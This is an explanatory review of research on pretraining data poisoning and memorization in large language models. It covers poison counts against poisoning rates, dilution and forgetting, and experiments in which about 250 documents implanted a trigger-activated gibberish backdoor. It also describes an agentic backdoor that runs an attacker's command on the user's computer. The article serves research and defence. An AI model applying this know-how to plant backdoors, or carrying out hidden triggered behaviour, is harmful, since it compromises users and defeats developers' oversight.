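# How few training documents it takes to implant a behaviour in a large language model

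## How training data is counted and how an implanted behaviour is measured

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers shape its behaviour by adjusting billions of numerical settings, called parameters, until it predicts the text of a very large corpus well. Most of that text usually comes from the public web, where anyone can publish, and no person reads more than a small fraction of the corpus. Can a few hundred documents, among hundreds of millions, change what the finished model does?

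A small number of training documents can sometimes implant a behaviour in a large language model, depending on the behaviour. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 250 documents made models of up to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish whenever a chosen phrase appeared in the input. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examines a harder behaviour to implant, running an attacker's command on the user's computer. In one test, 2,500 documents produced it on 1.4% of prompts. Models also often retain less of rare passages of ordinary text as the training corpus grows. These results use different units and tests, which need explaining first.

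### From a web page to a gradient step

Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A document is one item in the corpus, such as a web page, a scientific paper or a file of code. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an open model whose training data anyone can inspect. The model's main training mix holds 5.93 trillion tokens from 3.87 billion documents, or about 1,500 tokens per document. Research models train on less. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) used a corpus of 500 billion tokens. It reports that the 7,540 documents removed from this corpus were less than 0.002% of the total, so the corpus must have held more than 370 million documents.

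During training the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program scores it on the token that actually follows. The score is the loss. For a text of $T$ tokens it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

which is low when the model gave high probability to what came next. Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale, $e^{L}$. It measures how badly a model predicts a text, and a perplexity of 50 means that the model was about as uncertain as if it had to pick evenly among 50 tokens.

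Training updates a model's parameters once per batch, which combines many stretches of text, rather than after every document. In each update, called a gradient step, the program works out in which direction a small change to each parameter would lower the loss on that batch (the gradient), then moves all the parameters a short way in that direction. In *Pythia* (2023), a family of open models that poisoning researchers often use, a batch contains 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens. Olmo 3 uses batches of about 4 million tokens for its smaller model and 8 million for its larger one. If a batch is too big for the hardware, the program processes it in pieces and adds up the gradients. In an example from *The Life of a Token* (2026), the program processes 16 mini-batches of 32,768 tokens before updating the parameters once.

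*The Announcement Carries the Cue* (2026) explains that a sequence is a packed window rather than a single document. It contains either several short documents joined end to end or a slice from the middle of a long one. The model therefore processes a planted page alongside unrelated pages, and the planted page contributes only a small part of the averaged parameter update. A document of 1,680 tokens would make up 0.08% of a Pythia batch. A full Pythia run has 143,000 steps, so 250 such documents scattered at random would appear in fewer than one step in 500.

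The number of training steps that include poisoned data may matter, as well as the total number of poisoned samples. When Souly and colleagues put more poisoned samples in each batch, the model needed more of them in total to learn the behaviour. They suspect that a model has to take a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data, but they leave the question open.

All of this describes pretraining, the first and longest stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a large corpus. Developers of recent models often follow it with midtraining, a shorter run on selected material (100 billion tokens for Olmo 3). Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant or an agent. It usually includes supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for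 good results. Fine-tuning in general means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset of examples. The stage at which researchers measure the behaviour matters. Souly and colleagues tested their gibberish models during and at the end of pretraining, whereas Hu and colleagues' 1.4% figure is for an agent that had already gone through clean post-training.

### Poison count and poisoning rate

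A poisoned document is a training document that someone has written or altered to implant a chosen behaviour. The poison count is the number of poisoned documents or examples in the training data, and the poisoning rate is their share of that data, usually measured in tokens. With $k$ poisoned documents of $t$ tokens each in a corpus of $D$ tokens, the count is $k$ and the rate is $kt/D$. Either measure works for a single corpus, but if the corpus grows while the count stays fixed, the rate falls.

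By the textbook rule, training corpora grow in proportion to model size. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded in 2022 that reaching the lowest loss on a fixed compute budget requires increasing parameters and training tokens in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter; *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises this result. Their model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training at this ratio is called compute-optimal. A model with $N$ parameters then trains on $D = 20N$ tokens, so the rate for a fixed count is $kt/(20N)$, which is inversely proportional to model size.

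Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them total 420,000 tokens. The table compares that amount with three corpora and gives the number of such documents an attacker would need to maintain a poisoning rate of 0.1%, a level used in earlier research.

| Model and training ratio | Corpus (tokens) | Share taken by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
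| 600 million parameters, 20 tokens each | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 13 billion parameters, 20 tokens each | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |
| 8 billion parameters, 1,900 tokens each | 15.2 trillion | 0.0000028% | about 9 million |

The last column implies that large models are safe from all but attackers who can supply a great many documents, if the rate of poisoned documents determines whether an attack works. If the count determines it, model size offers no such protection, because every row has the same 250 documents. Anthropic, the AI company whose researchers ran the gibberish experiment with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, also criticises experiments that fix a percentage, because they assume volumes of poisoned text that would probably never exist.

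The table has a third row because hardly anyone now stops at 20 tokens per parameter. That ratio was always a rule of thumb, and *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) puts the optimum nearer 10 to 12 for its own models and data. More importantly, the ratio minimises only the compute used for training. A developer who expects heavy use will train a smaller model for much longer, because a smaller model takes less compute to run. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, for example, was trained on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) surveys 257 base models. Among those of the standard dense design, the median is about 6,800 tokens per parameter below 1 billion parameters, 1,040 from 1 to 10 billion, and 210 from 10 to 100 billion.

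At the median ratio for its class, a model of half a billion parameters would train on 3.4 trillion tokens and one of 30 billion parameters on 6.3 trillion, which is less than twice the data for sixty times the parameters. So in practice the rate for a fixed count probably falls much less from small models to large ones than the compute-optimal rule implies, and it falls mainly when developers move to bigger corpora. Experiments differ in whether the corpus grows with the model. Souly and colleagues let it grow in their main comparison. Hu and colleagues trained all three of their model sizes on the same 100 billion tokens, so count and rate both stayed fixed, and a difference between the sizes cannot show which of the two matters.

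Even the number of documents is an imprecise measure, because documents vary in length. The 2,500 documents of Hu and colleagues made up 0.0005% of their corpus, or 500,000 tokens, which is 200 tokens per document. That is ten times as many documents as in the gibberish experiment, but nearly the same number of tokens. Studies of memorization instead count how many times an identical passage recurs. Wei and colleagues inserted the same set of passages, with the same repetitions, into corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, where they made up 0.08% and 0.016% of the data. This is the simplest form of dilution, in which clean data is added while the number of rare documents stays the same, so their share falls.

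### What a rare text can leave behind

Measuring the effect of training documents requires as much care as counting them. A text that appears rarely in the training data can cause a model to memorise it verbatim, learn a fact, behave differently in response to a trigger, or change its general behaviour, and each of these effects needs a different test.

Memorization here means retention of a specific training text. The most sensitive test compares the model's loss on a passage with its loss on comparable passages it never trained on. A lower loss means that the model predicts the passage better and has retained something of it. Wei and colleagues randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, so that the texts with zero appearances serve as a baseline. Extraction is a tougher test, in which the researcher supplies the opening of the passage and checks whether the model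 reproduces the rest. Whether a model counts as having memorized a text after a given number of appearances depends partly on the test. For Wikipedia passages that appeared four times in the 100-billion-token corpus, the loss of the 8-billion-parameter model already differed clearly from the baseline, while a test of verbatim reproduction showed a clear difference only from 16 appearances.

A model can retain a fact without retaining the exact wording it was trained on, so the natural test is to ask a question. Wei and colleagues planted made-up biographies and then tried to recover single details, such as the university a person had attended. They either let the model write the answer or compared its loss on several candidate answers and took the one with the lowest loss as its choice. The results depended heavily on how much information the prompt contained. With most of the biography in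 the prompt, the larger model trained on 100 billion tokens was almost always right about biographies it had seen 16 times, but it did much worse with only the name.

A triggered behaviour, or backdoor, appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a small example, in which a model learns to name a country's capital correctly even when the user suggests the wrong city. In a fraction of the training examples, a short phrase precedes the question and the target answer agrees with the user, right or wrong. The trained model answers normally unless the phrase is present, in which case it agrees with the user. Ordinary testing would not reveal this unless the tester guessed the phrase.

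The main measure of a backdoor is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the implanted behaviour appears. A model that showed the behaviour on every input, with or without the trigger, would score 100%, so researchers also report clean accuracy, the share of inputs without the trigger on which the model behaves as it should. Souly and colleagues add near-trigger accuracy, the same check on inputs containing a phrase that only resembles the trigger. When the implanted behaviour was producing gibberish, there were no right or wrong answers to count, so they used perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is. They had each model continue 300 excerpts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the results. A rise of more than 50 meant that the text had visibly broken down.

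The attack success rate also depends on how many attempts are counted. Hu and colleagues ran each prompt 32 times and scored a success if the harmful command appeared at least once, because a deployed agent meets a trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. The reasoning is fair, but the resulting figures are not comparable with single-attempt ones. A behaviour with an independent 1% chance on each attempt would appear at least once in 32 attempts about 28% of the time. The 1.4% for 2,500 documents was measured this way, so the effect is weaker than it first looks. It is still above zero, and the same tasks without the trigger produced no harmful commands.

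A change in general behaviour needs no trigger. The model might become more willing to answer harmful questions, or less favourable towards some person or product, whoever is asking. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) tests for the first of these changes with its Harmful QA dataset. A general change appears on inputs without a trigger, whereas a backdoor has to leave behaviour on such inputs unchanged. At 4 billion parameters, for example, the backdoored models of Hu and colleagues averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the unpoisoned model. Thorough testing on such inputs is therefore likely to reveal a general change but very unlikely to reveal a backdoor.

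### Three views of what happens at scale

Researchers have come to three different conclusions about rare text as models and corpora grow.

Wei and colleagues hold that a text's effect depends on how often it occurs relative to the size of the corpus, so rare content is diluted away. They therefore recommend larger corpora to protect against memorization of sensitive data.

Souly and colleagues argue that a small, nearly constant number of poisoned documents is enough to implant a backdoor, however much clean data surrounds them. If they are right, an attacker needs about the same number of documents as the corpus grows, and has more places to plant them.

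*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* and the earlier *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) share the remaining view, that larger models learn a planted behaviour more readily and so need fewer examples of it. If so, poisoning would become easier as models grow, even if the amount of training data stayed the same.

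## The case that rare content is diluted away

Pretraining lowers the average loss over a whole corpus, and a rare text contributes little to an average. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the training tokens comes from planted text, the quantity that training reduces is

$$L_\varepsilon(\theta) = (1-\varepsilon)\,L_{\text{clean}}(\theta) + \varepsilon\,L_{\text{planted}}(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. Planted text pulls on the parameters in proportion to $\varepsilon$, and every clean document added to the corpus makes $\varepsilon$ smaller. Time works in the same direction. A model trains on most documents once or a few times, and each later gradient step adjusts the parameters to suit other text. Unless the planted text comes back, its effect should wear off.

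Forgetting probably accounts for more of the dilution in practice than averaging does. Wei and colleagues, for instance, used the same batch size for both of their corpora, so a planted text made up the same fraction of its batch in each and changed the parameters by about the same amount. The larger corpus added more training steps on clean text between the planted texts and after the last one.

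### Memorization in the Hubble models

Hubble, a suite of models that Wei and colleagues released in October 2025, is the most careful test of dilution. Its eight core models cover every combination of two sizes (1 and 8 billion parameters), two corpora (100 and 500 billion tokens) and two versions of the data, with and without the inserted texts. Those texts were passages from books and Wikipedia, sentences with a known paraphrase, biographies, chat logs and benchmark questions. Wei and colleagues chose the number of copies of each text at random, from 0 to 256, so easy passages were no more likely than hard ones to be repeated often.

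Each copy was inserted whole between two ordinary documents, and no training sequence contained more than one. The copies totalled 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger, and were spread across 818,000 sequences. The average batch contained 17 copies in the shorter run and 3.4 in the longer one.

When the inserted text appeared the same number of times, the 8-billion-parameter model retained less of it after training on 500 billion tokens than after 100 billion. This held on nearly every test for books, personal details and benchmark questions. Three extra models, each trained with only one of these kinds of inserted text, gave similar results to the main ones, so the different kinds did not interfere much with each other.

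In the larger corpus, a few copies of a text leave little trace. This is clearest when loss alone is used to tell inserted texts from those left out. The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen inserted text has a lower loss than a randomly chosen text the model never saw. Guessing would give 0.50.

| Copies among 500 billion tokens | Book passages | Biographies | Benchmark questions |
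|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

These are scores for the 8-billion-parameter model. The smaller one retained less, reaching only 0.73 for book passages at 64 copies.

If retention depended only on a text's share of the corpus, the larger corpus would need exactly five times as many copies for the same effect. Hubble cannot settle whether this is true, because it tests only two corpus sizes and increases the number of copies in fourfold steps. It establishes the direction of the effect but not its exact size.

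Wei and colleagues tested forgetting directly by training six more models, each with 1 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens and confining the inserted texts to one half or one quarter of the run. When the texts appeared only in the first quarter, the finished model had not memorized them. When they appeared only in the last quarter, it retained more, and would reproduce more, than a model trained on them throughout the run. Checkpoints saved during training show why, since memorization of passages and paraphrases with 256 copies rose until the copies stopped appearing and then declined. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend placing sensitive material early in training as well as diluting it. They ran the timing experiment only on 1-billion-parameter models, so it is unknown how quickly an 8-billion-parameter model would forget the same texts.

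Some of Hubble's other results fit the dilution view less well. In the smaller corpus, one copy of a benchmark question was enough to raise accuracy on PopQA, which asks for facts, and on HellaSwag and PIQA, which test common sense. The gain was mostly limited to the questions that had appeared, and on WinoGrande, a test of what a pronoun refers to, accuracy on unseen questions fell. The design aimed for more than a thousand texts that appeared only once, enough to reveal a small average gain even if the effect on any one text is almost undetectable.

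The near-perfect recovery of personal details after 16 copies is harder to dismiss. It came from the smaller corpus, with most of the biography already in the prompt, and occupations were much harder to recover than email addresses. But the 0.08% is the share of all the inserted texts together. They averaged about 98 tokens each, so 16 copies of a typical one come to about 1,560 tokens, less than two millionths of one per cent of the corpus. That is slightly shorter than a single poisoned document in the gibberish experiment of Souly and colleagues. Dilution weakens memorization, but a model can still memorize text that makes up an extremely small share of the corpus.

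Exact repetition was not necessary either. In another run, Wei and colleagues replaced the identical copies of each biography with differently worded versions. Given the rest of a biography, the 8-billion-parameter model then chose the missing detail correctly 89% of the time, compared with 100% after training on identical copies. Given only the person's name, it did better than the model trained on identical copies. Models trained on some of the biographies also assigned a higher probability to unseen biographies in the same format. Texts that share a pattern can therefore reinforce it even when each text is rare.

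### How much clean data it takes to forget

Benchmark questions often leak into training data, which may inflate a model's scores. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) measured how long this effect lasts. They trained models of up to 1.6 billion parameters and inserted questions from seven benchmarks into the training data, repeating each question between 4 and 144 times at random positions. They then compared accuracy on those questions with accuracy on 10,000 held-out questions.

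With model size fixed, training on more data shrank the model's advantage on questions it had already seen. A 124-million-parameter model trained on twice the compute-optimal amount of data scored 18 percentage points higher on questions it had seen 12 times than on questions it had not seen. At 15 times the compute-optimal amount, the difference was within the margin of error.

To separate forgetting from averaging, Bordt and colleagues then put all the repeated questions into one early stretch of a long run and trained on clean text afterwards. The model's advantage on the repeated questions peaked at the end of that stretch and then shrank. After about 12 billion more tokens, five times the compute-optimal amount for a model of this size, even questions with 144 copies gave no advantage. The advantage disappeared only when the clean text was new. When the model instead cycled through the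 same 100 million tokens, the loss on the repeated questions stayed below the loss on the others indefinitely.

A test on OLMo-7B, an open model of nearly 7 billion parameters, produced a similar result at a more realistic scale. Inserting four copies of each of four benchmarks partway through pretraining raised accuracy by an average of 17 points. After 25,000 more gradient steps, 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared. No significant advantage remained on two of the benchmarks, and an advantage of about 2 points remained on the other two.

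Part of the explanation lies in weight decay, a standard setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. If the learning rate at step $i$ is $\eta_i$ and the weight decay is $\lambda$, each step multiplies what is left of earlier updates by $1-\eta_i\lambda$. The fraction of an update from step $s$ that directly survives at a later step $t$ is therefore

$$(1-\eta_{s+1}\lambda)\,(1-\eta_{s+2}\lambda)\cdots(1-\eta_{t}\lambda).$$

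The finished model is thus a weighted sum of its starting values and all its updates, with old updates counting for less. Bordt and colleagues found that models forgot faster than this formula implies at each of four weight-decay settings, and that they forgot even with no weight decay. The Hubble timing runs fit that finding. With the learning rates and weight decay that Wei and colleagues list, roughly half of an update made at the end of the first quarter would survive to the end of the run, yet the models had forgotten the texts from that quarter. Later updates must have overwritten much of what the earlier ones stored.

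Because the formula needs only the training settings, it also gives a rough estimate for models too expensive to retrain. Using it, Bordt and colleagues conclude that OLMo-7B has probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data and Llama 3 405B the first 10%. This estimate is a heuristic, since early data also affects the later course of training and the formula omits that indirect influence.

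The same experiments show that dilution is limited, because larger models need more clean text to forget. Bordt and colleagues found that the forgetting curves of the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter OLMo models lined up when they stretched the smaller model's curve by 5.9, the ratio of the parameter counts, so the larger model took about 5.9 times as many tokens to forget. There is therefore no reason to expect much dilution when data grows only in proportion to model size, and their compute-optimal runs showed none. In those runs, four copies of a question raised accuracy by 6 points at 124 million parameters, 11 at 350 million, and about 16 at both 774 million and 1.6 billion.

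The other limit is repetition throughout training. Among questions inserted at random, those whose copies happened to be spread most evenly across the run gave a larger advantage than those whose copies clustered near the end. In Hubble, by contrast, texts packed into the last quarter left the strongest trace. The comparisons differ because the first sorts randomly scattered copies by position, while Hubble confines every copy to one quarter of the run, but early text had the weakest effect in both.

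Further training also erases much less of a model's memory of ordinary training data when it keeps including that data. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) compares Comma, an open language model, with DFM Decoder, which was made by training Comma further on a mixture that was still one-third text from Comma's original corpus. When prompted with openings from that corpus, DFM Decoder reproduced a stretch of at least 50 tokens in 11.4% of its outputs, compared with 13.6% for Comma.

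Benchmark questions also consist of ordinary language about ordinary subjects. Bordt and colleagues caution that models may forget random strings or uniquely identifying information differently, and a backdoor trigger can be such a string.

### Facts below a critical share

In the experiments so far, adding clean data weakened retention gradually. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, instead found a threshold. When the material to be learned fell below a certain share of the training data, models learned almost none of it, however long they trained. The researchers invented biographies for 320,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer, and mixed them with educational web pages. They varied the wording and order of the facts at every appearance, so that a model had to learn the facts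 themselves. They then tested whether the models could complete sentences such as one giving a named person's birthplace.

For a model of 70 million parameters trained on 32 billion tokens, accuracy was near zero when biographies made up 10% to 25% of the data, and climbed steadily only once their share passed 30%. For a model of 410 million parameters, given four times as many biographies, accuracy rose from near zero at a 30% share to 80% at a 40% share.

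The low scores at low shares do not seem to result from too few exposures to each person. To test this, Gu and colleagues kept the share at 20% and extended training to 512 billion tokens. By then the smaller model had been trained on each biography about 3,000 times and the larger one about 200 times. Both still scored near zero, although 3,000 exposures should have been enough. A planted skill, calculating the slope of a line through two points, showed a similar jump, so the effect is not limited to facts about people.

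Gu and colleagues explain the jump by limited capacity. Suppose that the loss on web text falls with the model's capacity $M$ as $C + A M^{-\alpha}$, in line with the usual scaling laws. One more unit of capacity spent on web text then lowers the loss by about $A\alpha M^{-\alpha-1}$. Spent on a fact, it lowers the loss in proportion to how frequently that fact comes up. A model that makes the best use of its capacity will store the fact only when the second saving is larger, which gives a threshold frequency of

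$$f_{\text{threshold}} \propto \frac{1}{M^{\alpha+1}}.$$

A model gains more by using its capacity for other content than for facts below the threshold, and further training does not change that. A larger model has already learned the most useful patterns in web text, so it gains less from using spare capacity on that text, and storing rarer facts becomes worthwhile. In an experiment with biographies of widely varying frequency, the measured exponent was 1.15, reasonably close to the theoretical prediction of 1.28. Three families of released models followed the same pattern on questions about real people and things, with Wikipedia page views used as a proxy for frequency in the training data.

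The theory also explains an odd result. When Gu and colleagues removed almost half of the 410-million-parameter model's biographies and repeated the rest more often, its accuracy on the full set rose from near zero to about 40%. Removing slightly less left accuracy near zero. Learning depends on how often each fact appears, and the whole collection's share of the training data matters only because it affects that frequency.

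The critical share of around 30% is divided among 320,000 people, so each biography makes up only about 0.0001% of the training tokens. The existence of a threshold supports the dilution view, but a few hundred poisoned documents do not necessarily fall below it.

### Damage to average quality

A model's general quality is hard to spoil through its training data. *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data* (2025) reports that the loss rose by only 0.2% when random noise made up 5% of the data, and that even at 20%, training did not collapse and the loss kept falling. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) offers a possible reason: language is redundant, so a partly corrupted passage still carries useful information about grammar and context.

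Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, work out how such damage should grow with the poisoning rate $\varepsilon$. They measure it as the relative rise in perplexity on clean text,

$$\Delta(\varepsilon) = \frac{\text{perplexity of the poisoned model}}{\text{perplexity of a matching clean model}} - 1.$$

The argument starts from a proof that, under smoothness assumptions, this damage grows with the square of the poisoning rate $\varepsilon$. A case with one parameter shows why. Let the clean loss be $\theta^2/2$, which is lowest at $\theta = 0$, and the poisoned loss $(\theta-1)^2/2$, which is lowest at $\theta = 1$. The mixture $(1-\varepsilon)\theta^2/2 + \varepsilon(\theta-1)^2/2$ is lowest at $\theta = \varepsilon$. The parameter has moved by $\varepsilon$, but the clean loss has risen by only $\varepsilon^2/2$, because its curve is flat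 at the minimum. The general proof extends this argument to many parameters. It assumes that the loss functions are analytic, which is a strong form of smoothness, and that the clean model is at a minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction.

On these assumptions, diluting the poisoned data reduces the damage faster than it reduces the poisoning rate. Ten times as much clean data cuts the rate to about a tenth and the damage to about a hundredth.

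Real training runs did not follow the square law. Halder and colleagues trained pairs of poisoned and clean models, from 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and found that the damage followed $\Delta \approx C\varepsilon^a$, where the exponent $a$ was not a whole number and changed with model size and training time. The smoothness assumptions allow only whole-number powers, so at least one of them must fail.

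Their proposed explanation is that pretraining stops before it reaches a minimum. Some directions in parameter space are so flat that training has barely begun to move along them. As training time $T$ grows, the clean signal still to be learned shrinks, say as $T^{-\beta}$, while the influence of the poison builds up, say as $T^{\gamma}$. The damage then has one part proportional to $\varepsilon T^{\gamma-\beta}$ and another proportional to $\varepsilon^2T^{2\gamma}$. The two are equal when $T$ is proportional to $\varepsilon^{-1/(\beta+\gamma)}$, and putting that time back into either part gives

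$$a = \frac{2\beta}{\beta+\gamma}.$$

The theory assumes that $\beta$ is larger than $\gamma$, which puts the exponent between 1 and 2, so damage still falls faster than the poisoning rate. Halder and colleagues associate this case with larger models. In smaller models, they report an exponent that starts near 1 and falls during training. Their link to language models is a hypothesis, and it also requires training to last about as long as the balancing time.

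The exactly solvable part of the theory concerns a much simpler system, a regression with many separate features. Each example carries information about only one feature, so only clean examples of that feature can dilute the poison in it. The data includes rare, extreme values, which the learner clips at some level $\tau$. A higher level preserves more of the clean signal but gives each poisoned example more influence. If every feature has plenty of clean data, the poison is diluted and adds an error proportional to $(\varepsilon\tau)^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoning rate. If each feature has only a few examples, a single poisoned one can dominate. The error is then proportional to $\tau^2$ in the affected features, whose share is proportional to $\varepsilon$, so the overall error is proportional to $\varepsilon\tau^2$. In one simulated case, the best choice of $\tau$ leaves damage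 proportional to $\varepsilon$ with ample data but to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ with scarce data. Cutting the poisoning rate a hundredfold therefore reduces the damage a hundredfold with ample data but only tenfold with scarce data.

All of these results describe performance on clean text. Halder and colleagues used higher poisoning rates than attack studies do because they wanted to measure overall degradation. They did not test whether any backdoor worked. A backdoor has little effect on performance on clean text because its trigger hardly ever occurs there.

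Ordinary probability shows how far apart the two questions are. Let $P(x)$ and $Q(x)$ be how often an input $x$ occurs in clean and in planted text. A model that predicted the mixture perfectly would blend the clean and planted continuations of $x$, giving the planted one a weight of

$$w(x) = \frac{\varepsilon\,Q(x)}{(1-\varepsilon)\,P(x)+\varepsilon\,Q(x)}.$$

For a common phrase, $P(x)$ is large and the weight shrinks as clean data accumulates. But if a trigger never occurs in clean text, $P(x)$ is zero and the weight is 1 at any poisoning rate above zero, because clean data contains no competing example of what should follow the trigger. Averaging alone therefore does not remove the planted continuation, though a real model with finite capacity and training time may fail to learn it or may forget it.

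### What dilution predicts for a backdoor

In its simplest form, the dilution view predicts that the number of documents an attacker needs grows in proportion to the corpus. If 250 documents were barely enough for a 600-million-parameter model trained on 12 billion tokens, an attacker would need about 5,400 for a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens, and more than 300,000 for a corpus of 15.2 trillion tokens.

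The evidence on forgetting and capacity supports the prediction that the amount of clean data per parameter matters more than the total. Bordt and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for forgetting grows in proportion to model size. The threshold formula of Gu and colleagues also supports this, although they do not apply it to backdoors. If capacity is proportional to parameters, then in compute-optimal training the share of a fixed number of documents falls as $1/M$, while the threshold falls slightly faster, as $1/M^{1.15}$ on their measured exponent. The same documents would therefore stay at least as far above the threshold as models grew. On this account, the number of documents needed should stay roughly constant as long as data and parameters grow together.

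Dilution would return if developers trained models on far more than the compute-optimal amount of data. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 1,900 tokens per parameter gets 95 times that amount. If the number of documents needed to implant a behaviour rose in proportion, it would go from 250 to nearly 24,000.

Both versions make further testable predictions. Poisoned documents that appear only early in pretraining should leave a weaker backdoor than the same number spread throughout, and later training on clean data should weaken the backdoor, more slowly in larger models. If behaviours have thresholds as facts do, the attack success rate should rise sharply from near zero to a high value over a narrow range of poisoned document counts. The most direct test is to add clean data while keeping the model and the number of poisoned documents the same. If the backdoor stayed just as strong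 however much clean data was added, both versions would be wrong about backdoors.

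## The case that a small fixed number of documents is enough

Souly and colleagues tested the dilution view by holding the number of poisoned documents fixed while increasing the amount of clean data. In October 2025 they reported results from 72 models that they had trained from scratch. The largest corpus was more than 40 times the size of the smallest, yet 250 poisoned documents implanted the behaviour in every model and 100 implanted it in none.

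### Seventy-two models trained from scratch

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, the compute-optimal amount, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions into the training data for each of these eight combinations of model and corpus, and trained each of the resulting 24 configurations three times with different random seeds to see how much the results varied by chance.

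The planted behaviour was to produce gibberish after a trigger, and each poisoned document contained the trigger followed by gibberish. Security researchers call this a denial-of-service attack, because someone could put the trigger on a web page to make a model useless whenever it read that page. The choice was partly for convenience, since a model shows this behaviour without post-training and researchers can therefore measure it throughout pretraining. With a backdoor that produces insecure code, for example, they would have to fine-tune the model to write code before they could measure the backdoor reliably.

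With 250 documents, perplexity after the trigger rose by more than 200 at every model size, well above the threshold of 50 for visibly broken text. The table's values for the compute-optimal models are approximate and come from Anthropic's published charts of these runs. Poisoned documents arrived at a steady average rate, so the point in training where a curve rises above zero shows how many the model had seen by then.

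| Model size | Clean tokens | Clean tokens per poisoned document | Documents seen when breakdown began | Rise in perplexity late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 48 million | about 190 | about 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 160 million | about 110 | 410 to 520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 560 million | 140 to 150 | 400 to 500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 1.04 billion | 140 to 150 | 400 to 500 |

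The largest model needed slightly fewer documents than the smallest. If the required number had grown in proportion to the corpus, the largest model would have needed about 22 times as many as the smallest, or more than 4,000.

With 500 poisoned documents, the four model sizes gave similar results. All stayed near zero for the first 20% to 25% of training (the first 100 to 125 poisoned documents), then rose together and finished between about 355 and 460. For the three larger models, doubling the number of documents made the breakdown happen earlier but not more severe.

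The failure at 100 documents is also consistent with a fixed number being enough. In the other runs, the breakdown usually began only after more than 100 documents, so a run with 100 would have ended just before the behaviour appeared. But 100 documents were also a smaller share of the training data than 250 would have been, which could explain the failure on the dilution view.

The runs on half and double the usual amount of data rule out a minimum poisoning rate, even one that differs between model sizes, because they change the amount of clean text without changing the model. At 600 million parameters, the attack failed with 100 documents among 6 billion tokens, which made up 0.0028% of the data. It worked at the same model size with 250 documents among 24 billion tokens, which made up 0.0018%. At 2 billion parameters, the attack failed at a rate of 0.00084% and worked at 0.00053%.

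These runs also count against the version of the dilution view based on clean data per parameter. If that version were right, halving the data for a given model should halve the number of documents required. The 2-billion-parameter model began to break down after about 110 documents on the usual amount of data, so about 55 should have been enough on half as much, but 100 were too few. In Anthropic's charts, the jump comes after 100 to 200 documents on all three corpora for this model, and after 150 to 250 for the 600-million-parameter model.

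Souly and colleagues did not vary the corpus size for the two larger models, but their runs with 250 and 500 documents allow a similar comparison. At 7 billion parameters, a poisoned document arrived every 560 million tokens on average in the 250-document run and every 280 million in the 500-document run. The breakdown began after nearly the same number of poisoned documents in both, so doubling the clean text between poisoned documents made little difference. The two curves matched less well at 600 million parameters. The smallest model may have lost some of what it learned from one poisoned document before reaching the next.

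### Teaching a partly trained model to switch language

Gibberish is an unusually crude target, so Souly and colleagues ran a second set of experiments with a more specific one, in which the trigger should make the model switch from English to German. They wanted a behaviour that a model would never show unprompted during pretraining. Compliance with harmful requests was unsuitable because a model without safety training complies anyway.

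To save computing time, Souly and colleagues started from published checkpoints of Pythia's 6.9-billion-parameter model, which are copies saved partway through training. Pythia's developers also released the internal state of the training program, so anyone can resume a run almost exactly as it was. Souly and colleagues resumed from the halfway point, after 71,000 of 143,000 batches, and trained for 300 more batches with between 0.1% and 5% of the sequences poisoned. At 1,024 sequences per batch, that is about 300 poisoned sequences at the lowest rate and 15,000 at the highest.

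At a lower poisoning rate, a model trains on more clean text before it reaches a given number of poisoned sequences. This made almost no difference to the attack success rate. When Souly and colleagues plotted that rate against the number of poisoned sequences seen so far, the points from runs with very different poisoning rates overlapped. The test is less demanding than the main experiment because the model had little time to forget. All 300 steps together cover about 630 million tokens, less than the average gap between two poisoned documents in the 13-billion-parameter runs.

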